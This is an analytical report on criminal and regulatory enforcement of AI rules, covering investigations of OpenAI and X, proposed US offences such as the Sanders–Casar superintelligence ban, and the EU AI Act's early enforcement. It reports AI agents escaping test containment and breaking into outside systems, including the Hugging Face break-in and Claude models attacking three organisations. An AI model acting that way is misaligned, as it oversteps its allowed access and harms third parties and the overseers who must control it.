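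In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people and injured six at Florida State University a year earlier. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons, ammunition, and when and where he would find more people. Uthmeier said that if a person had given this advice, "we would be charging them with murder". His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual information widely available online and hadn't encouraged the attack.

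The theory relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as if they had committed it. Intent is again the difficulty, because helping someone commit a crime is usually criminal only if the helper wants the crime to succeed, and it would be very surprising if anyone at OpenAI had wanted this. A charge of manslaughter through culpable negligence wouldn't require that intent, but Florida would have to trace the deaths to a grossly careless decision by the company.

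Just Security compares two federal cases to show when companies tend to be held criminally liable for their customers' crimes. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its rules. Several executives were convicted. FedEx kept delivering for online pharmacies after officials had warned it about illegal sales, but it treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A general-purpose chatbot looks much more like FedEx than Backpage, unless investigators find that OpenAI shaped the product to help criminals.

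Florida's civil case is separate and cannot lead to a conviction. Fortune (2026) reported that the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and misled the public about ChatGPT's risks. The state's September request for an order to stop OpenAI's development work is part of this case (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026).

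Prosecutors had announced no charges from the criminal investigation by early December. In September Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). This suggests that he may see limits in the existing law.

The French case has gone further. Paris prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025, after a member of parliament complained that its algorithms were biased. They widened the investigation when Grok produced posts that appeared to deny the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and when sexual deepfakes spread on the platform. Police searched X's French offices in February 2026. Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews in April.

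In early May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France a formal investigation requires serious or consistent evidence, but judges can still drop the case. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. None of them has been convicted.

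The alleged offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, spreading deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. These are mostly crimes about content, so prosecutors could bring similar charges against a platform without an AI model, and they don't have to show that xAI tested Grok badly. But complicity requires knowingly helping, so the judges will have to ask what managers knew about the images and when. The prosecutors also told American authorities that someone may have deliberately stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the companies' value, and proof of that would remove the weakness in their case on intent.

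The newest criminal investigation is in Arizona, where Attorney General Kris Mayes said on 18 November that her office was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* reports that she declined to name the other companies or the banks. Her office has not announced any charges.

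## Proposals to make unsafe AI development a crime

Existing criminal law fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, mainly because prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the intrusion. A legislature can avoid this problem by creating a new offence, such as causing harm with AI, breaching a specific safety duty, or building a prohibited kind of system. American politicians have proposed all three, but none of the proposals below is law.

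### California's perjury clause

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally carried a criminal penalty. A senior officer of each large developer would have had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was following the law. In California, perjury means swearing to something you know is false, and it is punishable by up to four years in prison.

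An officer who honestly believed a mistaken certificate would have committed no crime under the bill, so some opponents in the technology industry were wrong to warn that founders could go to prison if a stranger misused their model. But their worry had some basis, because the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard so vague that few people would be comfortable swearing they had met it.

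Under early drafts of SB 1047, a developer's lie could have led to prison. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed that clause in August 2024, along with making other changes meant to win over critics. This left only civil penalties, but Newsom still vetoed the bill the next month. Its successor, SB 53, also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

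### Defying a federal ban

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced a bipartisan bill, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have tested their own models and submitted the results, which the office would have had 90 days to assess. The head of the office could have prohibited a model's release if its developer hadn't done enough to reduce biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks.

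Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The crime would have been fairly easy to prove, since the office would have had to notify the developer of the ban and explain it. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary.

But the offence had two large gaps. The office could ban a model only after a review, which began when the developer gave notice, so a developer that released a model without giving notice would apparently have risked only the bill's civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The offence also covered only models that left the developer's custody, so it wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's internal tests.

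S. 5616 lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended. Earlier in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, had drafted a broader model bill that combined permits and hardware monitoring with civil and criminal liability, as thezvi describes in *RTFB*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much harsher bill on 3 September 2026. They had released only a summary at that point, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced the full text in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

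The bill's definition of superintelligence became narrower over time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, however poor it is at other things.

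The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", so the narrower definition makes less difference than it seems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, says this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions.

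The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including deploying it only inside a company. OpenAI's research prototype would almost certainly have been illegal before it reached Hugging Face. But the bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use.

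The bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU AI Act. Developers could not train or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they hadn't already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After the pause, developers would need the department's approval before deploying such systems publicly.

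Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that under the bill, some company decision-makers and people acting outside any company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

Sanders and Casar compare the 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair on sentence length, and the proposed penalty is even slightly lighter, since the main federal offence of making an atomic weapon carries at least 25 years. But that offence requires a person to take part knowingly. It is also much easier to tell whether something is an atomic bomb than whether a model has a trait that could lead to superintelligence.

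The bills are still in committee and will lapse in early January. Sanders plans to revive the legislation in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. President Trump would be unlikely to sign either proposal, since his June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

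### Dissolving a company

Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and forces it to dissolve permanently. According to Tom's Guide, under the bill as introduced, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved in the violation.

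American law already has milder versions of this penalty. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses it. Federal sentencing guidelines tell judges to take all the net assets of an organisation that operated mainly for a criminal purpose. Prosecutors rarely come close to either outcome with a large, otherwise lawful business.

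The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows one reason for their caution. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. The conviction meant that Andersen could no longer audit public companies, and the firm collapsed. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had never done any work for Enron. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

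Dissolution would also affect developers unevenly. It would end a company that only makes AI, but dissolving Google over a model trained by its DeepMind laboratory would shut down a search engine, an email service and a phone operating system too. Few prosecutors would ask for that, so forfeiture of the model and the chips that trained it is a more credible threat against a company of that size.

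A dissolved company's model weights would still exist, and its researchers could work for a competitor, so dissolution alone might do little more than move a dangerous project to another company. The forfeiture rule and the industry ban partly address this.

### Khanna's call for criminal sanctions

In mid-September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, replied that anyone creating an AI that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction". He also wanted to ban self-improving AI.

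The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* quotes only one member of Congress, Khanna, on criminal penalties, despite the plural "lawmakers" in its headline. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to recall Congress to pass safeguards. Johnson refused and warned about losing the AI race to China.

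| Proposal | Forbidden act | State of mind | Defendant | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early drafts | Falsely certifying compliance | Knowing that the statement is false | Officer who signs | 4 years | Clause removed August 2024; bill vetoed |
| S. 5616 | Releasing a model that the federal office has prohibited | Knowledge | Anyone who releases it | 10 years | Lapsed January 2025 |
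| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building, holding, funding or using a forbidden system; breaking the pause | Recklessness, for certain provisions | Some decision-makers; people outside companies; companies | 20 years; dissolution for companies | In committee |
| Khanna's call | Creating an AI that does illegal things | Not stated | Its creators | Not stated | No bill |

### Harm that no fine can cover

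Supporters of new offences argue that unsafe AI development could cause harm greater than any fine a company could pay. Shavell, who analysed this problem for civil liability, argued in "Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent" (1985) that prison is most useful in this situation. Fines are better when offenders can afford them, because imprisoning people costs society a lot.

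The argument is sound but incomplete, because prison sentences have a limit too. A manager can serve at most a lifetime in prison, whether the disaster kills a hundred people or a million, so the penalty can't match the full harm of a catastrophe.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to bans that define the forbidden AI by its potential to cause human extinction, because punishment after a catastrophe is useless if nobody survives. The law has to apply earlier, to a risky condition that a court can identify before the harm occurs.

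Criminal trials are slow. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a 2016 hack. A developer could train and replace several generations of models in those six years. Criminal law therefore can't stop a dangerous model quickly, but it can make people obey an order to stop, as it did with the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic.

### Managers who fear prison

An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that executives would be more careful if they knew they might "spend much of the rest of their lives in prison". The argument has some force because shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines. How far such threats have changed corporate behaviour in other industries is a separate empirical question.

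Common Dreams compares careless AI testing to drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. The comparison is good, but it supports a narrower law than the article seems to propose. Drunk driving laws work partly because they set a precise blood-alcohol limit that police can measure. The article's examples, such as an AI that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes crashes, are all cases where the harm has already occurred. A closer equivalent to a blood-alcohol limit would be a law making it a crime to test a hacking model on a network with a live internet connection.

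Fear of prison can also make managers hide accidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to say much less if the disclosure could have sent someone to prison.

Suppose a manager who reports an escaped agent has a 30% chance of going to prison for the escape, and one who hides it has a 10% chance of being caught and imprisoned. Hiding it carries a shorter expected sentence unless the total sentence for those caught is more than three times as long. If the original offence carries five years, the cover-up would have to add more than ten.

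A legislature could instead make reporting safer, for example by barring prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report against the people who made it. Prosecutors could still bring a case with other evidence. A guilty manager would occasionally escape conviction, but the authorities would learn about many more accidents.

Another risk is that junior staff take the blame. An engineer's name is on the command that started the test, while the executive who cut the safety budget may have left no record. The Sanders–Casar bill handles this reasonably well by aiming the prison terms at decision-makers. Britain's rule that a company must name a responsible senior manager is another solution, provided the manager really has the power to stop a project.

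Safety-minded researchers might leave because they take the legal risk more seriously than reckless colleagues do. The Sanders–Casar bill could be especially hard on them because deception is one of the traits it bans, and safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people so that they can study how to detect deception. Unless the law exempted this work, the researchers doing it would risk prison.

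But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. We can't tell from a few endorsements how many other employees would resign, but they suggest that a criminal law could help safety staff by giving them a much better answer when a manager tells them to hurry.

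### Conduct with no acceptable price

Many people think companies shouldn't be able to buy the right to take certain risks, and that risking millions of lives is the clearest example. Casar made a related point when he said that letting AI companies set rules based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that the companies have set such limits themselves. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises. A criminal law would stop a company from quietly changing its promise when a competitor got ahead.

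However, a legislature has to define what it forbids. Under the American Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it prohibits and must not leave police and prosecutors to make up the standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, as too vague, part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence sounds at least as vague, and nobody has seen a superintelligence to compare it with.

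A developer might still lose a challenge based on *Johnson*. The court objected mainly that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, and it said that juries can usually assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. The six listed traits also make the bill clearer than its general definition alone would, but their wording is still open to dispute. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason leaves open whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

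The problem is worse because a developer may not know what a model can do until training is finished. By the time a test reveals a banned trait, the developer has already built the model and possesses it. A fairer law would give the developer a short period to report the trait and then remove it or restrict access to the model, and would punish anyone who carried on.

The lawyer's take on AGI bans recommends precise thresholds and strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. It notes that nuclear treaties banned concrete precursors to weapons, and a limit on computing power would be similarly easy to understand. But a well-designed model below the limit can be more dangerous than a poorly designed one above it, and strict liability is hard to defend when the penalty is 20 years in prison. A precise threshold still seems worth having, but prosecutors should have to prove that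 the defendant knew the company had crossed it.

### Whether prosecutors are harder to capture

Companies spend years lobbying the agencies that supervise them, and they hire those agencies' former officials. A prosecutor has no continuing relationship with a developer, and a jury decides the case. On this view, a developer would find it easier to persuade a regulator to be lenient than to escape a criminal charge.

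The argument is much weaker for federal prosecutors, who answer to the President. Common Dreams, which makes the case for prosecution, doesn't trust the current Justice Department any more than it trusts the regulators, and hopes the states will prosecute instead. Only the federal government can prosecute federal crimes, so the argument favours new offences in state law over a federal one like Sanders and Casar's.

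State prosecutors are harder to capture all at once because there are so many of them. Most state attorneys general are elected, and charging a famous chief executive is a good way to get publicity. A developer could face 20 investigations by officials who disagree about what the law means.

Selective prosecution is a danger at both levels. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that the proposed department could become politicised, which is plausible after the government's disputes with Anthropic earlier in 2026. A company that thinks officials have singled it out has little chance of proving it. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants who allege discriminatory prosecution must produce evidence that the government spared others in a similar position before they can demand its files. There are so few frontier developers that a company may have no similar one to cite.

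### Which crimes the objections hit

| Objection | Causing harm | Breaching a specific duty | Building a forbidden system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague law | Moderate: the harm is clear, the required care may not be | Weak if the duty is precise | Strong unless the law uses a measurable threshold |
| Hidden accidents | Strong | Weak for a duty to report; otherwise moderate | Strong |
| Junior staff take the blame | Strong | Weak if the law names a manager | Moderate |
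| Safety researchers leave | Moderate | Weak | Strong without a research exemption |
| Selective prosecution | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Slow trials | Strong | Weak when the duty is to obey an order | Moderate |

Making it a crime to cause harm is the easiest approach to justify to the public, but probably the least useful for preventing a catastrophe. It also brings back the problem of intent. Khanna's version would presumably cover an agent that hacks a bank, but he didn't say whether its creator must have intended the hack, foreseen it or merely been careless.

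Of the three crimes, only that of building a forbidden system directly targets the danger Sanders and Casar worry about most, a model that nobody can control once it exists. If they are right about that danger, many of the objections are reasons to improve the ban. A computing threshold, an exemption for small research models and a chance to report a banned trait would address a good part of them.

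Crimes of breaching a duty rate best in the table, and both older proposals took this form. The objection about selective prosecution still applies, because a long technical code gives officials many small breaches to choose from. It would be better to reserve prison for a few duties whose breach is serious and easy to recognise, such as telling the truth to the authorities, reporting an escape and obeying an order to stop.

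A law making unsafe AI development a crime can only be as strict as the duty it enforces. California lets each developer write its own safety framework. If breaking that framework became a crime, the company's lawyers would have a strong incentive to rewrite it with as few firm promises as possible.

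## Whether AI rules called mandatory are enforced

Several AI rules that governments call mandatory are now old enough to have a track record. For each one, we can check whom it bound, who could punish a breach and how many companies complied.

### The EU's year of duties without sanctions

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the next year the Commission could not investigate or fine providers that ignored them. During that year, the duties were law but not mandatory in any of the three senses, because a provider that refused to comply faced no penalty, exclusion from the market or prosecution under the Act.

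One of these duties is easy for outsiders to check. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content using an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had published none. It reviewed five summaries for other models, and four passed. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, received only A grades, so the duty should not have been too difficult for a company like Google. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the large developers were exploiting the Commission's lack of enforcement powers.

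By 7 August 2026, five days after those powers began, the number of public summaries had risen to 39, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a count by a research group in Dublin. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, but developers had also had more time to write summaries and had released more models that needed one. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

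Many of the summaries were poor. AIAL mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Under the template, providers should name the websites their crawlers visited, but none did. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. AIAL also had trouble finding the summaries and came across some almost by accident.

During the first year, the Commission also depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it has no legal power to demand access either. The institute's technical staff and relationship with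 Anthropic seem to have mattered more than legal powers.

The EU has postponed other duties in the Act before they took effect. The newly adopted Digital Omnibus delays the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer's account from a firm that represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives it as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published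 a detailed training-data summary nor taken part in the informal compliance dialogues.

The Office was therefore using its formal powers on companies that had ignored its informal approach, as it had said it would. Chinese companies were among those that received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean that the recipient has broken the law.

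The Office had to do this with few people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. It also had to consider Washington's reaction, since President Trump had threatened the EU over an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

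OpenAI and Anthropic needed closer attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had attacked three organisations. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models real internet access, and they got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before they became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

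By November the Commission was less satisfied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that her staff had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she said the companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

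The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models.

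### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

To fine either company over these incidents, the Commission will have to show that the Act applied to the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use.

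Lawyers disagree about how these provisions fit together. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act covers models used only inside a company, and tests them against the research exceptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume an unreleased model is outside the Act.

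A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The Commission could then punish the developer for reporting the escape late, but not for the weak containment that allowed it.

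Bloomberg's sources suggested a more useful theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. It is strongest for models already on sale. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol before the model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so if Sol was available in Europe, OpenAI already had Article 55 duties for it. The theory is harder to apply to the research prototype, which did most of the damage but never went on sale. OpenAI could reply that the copies of Sol in the test were also part of its research.

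OpenAI could also argue that the break-in ended in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. EU law forbids retroactive criminal penalties, and a very large fine under the Act probably counts as one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, for example that a company still hadn't fully reported an incident or improved its risk assessment.

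### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 had a penalty from the start. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

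For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and outsiders usually can't see what software an employer uses. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its managers still make the final choice. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean either a breach or a lawful exemption.

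Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. If an employer publishes an audit showing that its software rejects many more women than men, a rejected candidate could use the audit in a discrimination lawsuit, so the employer may prefer to risk a small city fine.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says the review found significant enforcement gaps. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. It found one problem when it checked 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters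 didn't reach the right department.

The department has changed since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to its staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). In the autumn the department warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop them from escaping liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming their technology. Its biggest success so far, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

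### The first alleged breach of SB 53

Less than six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had released it without safeguards against misalignment, which are precautions in case a model deceives people or works against their wishes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required these safeguards for any model with that rating.

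OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune, but said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

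By early December the Attorney General's office had announced no action on the complaint. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but under older laws. Nobody outside the office knows whether it thought the accusation was wrong, found it too hard to prove or never examined it closely.

SB 53 made the accusation possible by requiring both OpenAI's framework and its report on the model, which The Midas Project could then compare. But the accusation depends on what a sentence in the framework means. OpenAI wrote that sentence and can change it for future models, as long as it publishes the change with its reasons.

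### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year before the government would impose fines. The act's safety duties apply only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet other conditions. When the act took effect, the science ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that qualified, so the duties may not bind any developer for now.

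Japan's AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties. Under it, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses, give advice and publish what they find. The government still has some influence. When Grok was producing sexualised images of real people in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the minister Kimi Onoda said that legal measures were possible if it didn't. By then X had announced tighter limits under pressure from several countries, so the effect of Japan's request is unclear.

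China makes compliance a condition of market entry. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard sets out the tests, including one in which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it isn't supposed to answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

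Chinese authorities also remove products. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store just before the rules took effect. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The campaign's targets included unfiled services.

Some of the same companies appear to behave differently in Europe. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all filed their chatbots in China in 2023, but in August 2026 AIAL could find a European training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Some of their models may be exempt because of their age or because they aren't offered in the EU. Still, the contrast suggests that these companies can complete the required paperwork when they would otherwise lose an important market.

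China's system is a weaker example for frontier safety than these figures suggest. Its tests mostly cover political and other forbidden content, which officials can check for by typing in questions. The rules also exempt research and development that doesn't serve the Chinese public, so they wouldn't have required an assessment of an internal test like OpenAI's.

### Voluntary rules with force behind them

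Some voluntary rules have more influence than Japan's or South Korea's statutes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 only asks developers to submit advanced models before release. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Soon after, OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request.

A developer that declines a voluntary review now has to consider the risk of a compulsory order. Taking part may not protect it, however, since the government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release. The order therefore gives developers a strong reason to please officials but does not specify what would be enough. This makes it more powerful than SB 53 in one way, but much less predictable.

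Signing the EU's code of practice is optional, but refusing can mean more work. Soares reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has said it may ask such companies for more information. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

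Companies have a mixed record of keeping promises when they are under less pressure to do so. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 against a detailed rubric, using their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

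The low score for security may understate how well companies protect their weights. The study measures whether the public can verify that a company kept its promise, and a company can protect its weights well without publishing details that might help thieves.

In a later promise that was easier to check, 20 companies agreed at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR, an evaluation group, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. So most kept the promise at least in form, without any fine, and some of the others may not have been building frontier models. SB 53 has since required the largest developers by law to publish such frameworks.

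### Weak penalties, vague duties and poor detection

When few companies comply with a rule, legislators often want to raise the fine. A higher fine helps if companies know what the rule requires, expect the authority to notice a breach, and have decided that breaking the rule is cheaper than complying. It helps much less if the duty is vague or nobody checks for breaches.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a fine of at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500, probably far more than an audit would cost. The employer can still feel safe without an audit because it can argue that its tool isn't covered, and because the city received only two complaints in about two years.

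| Rule | Record | Main reason for the shortfall | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summaries, before August 2026 | None from leading developers by March | No penalty | The power to fine |
| EU training-data summaries, since August 2026 | 39 found, mostly of poor quality | Little checking of what they contain | Spot checks and a few early fines |
| EU incident reports | Reports made, but the overall picture incomplete | Developers don't always know what their agents did | A clear duty to monitor tests |
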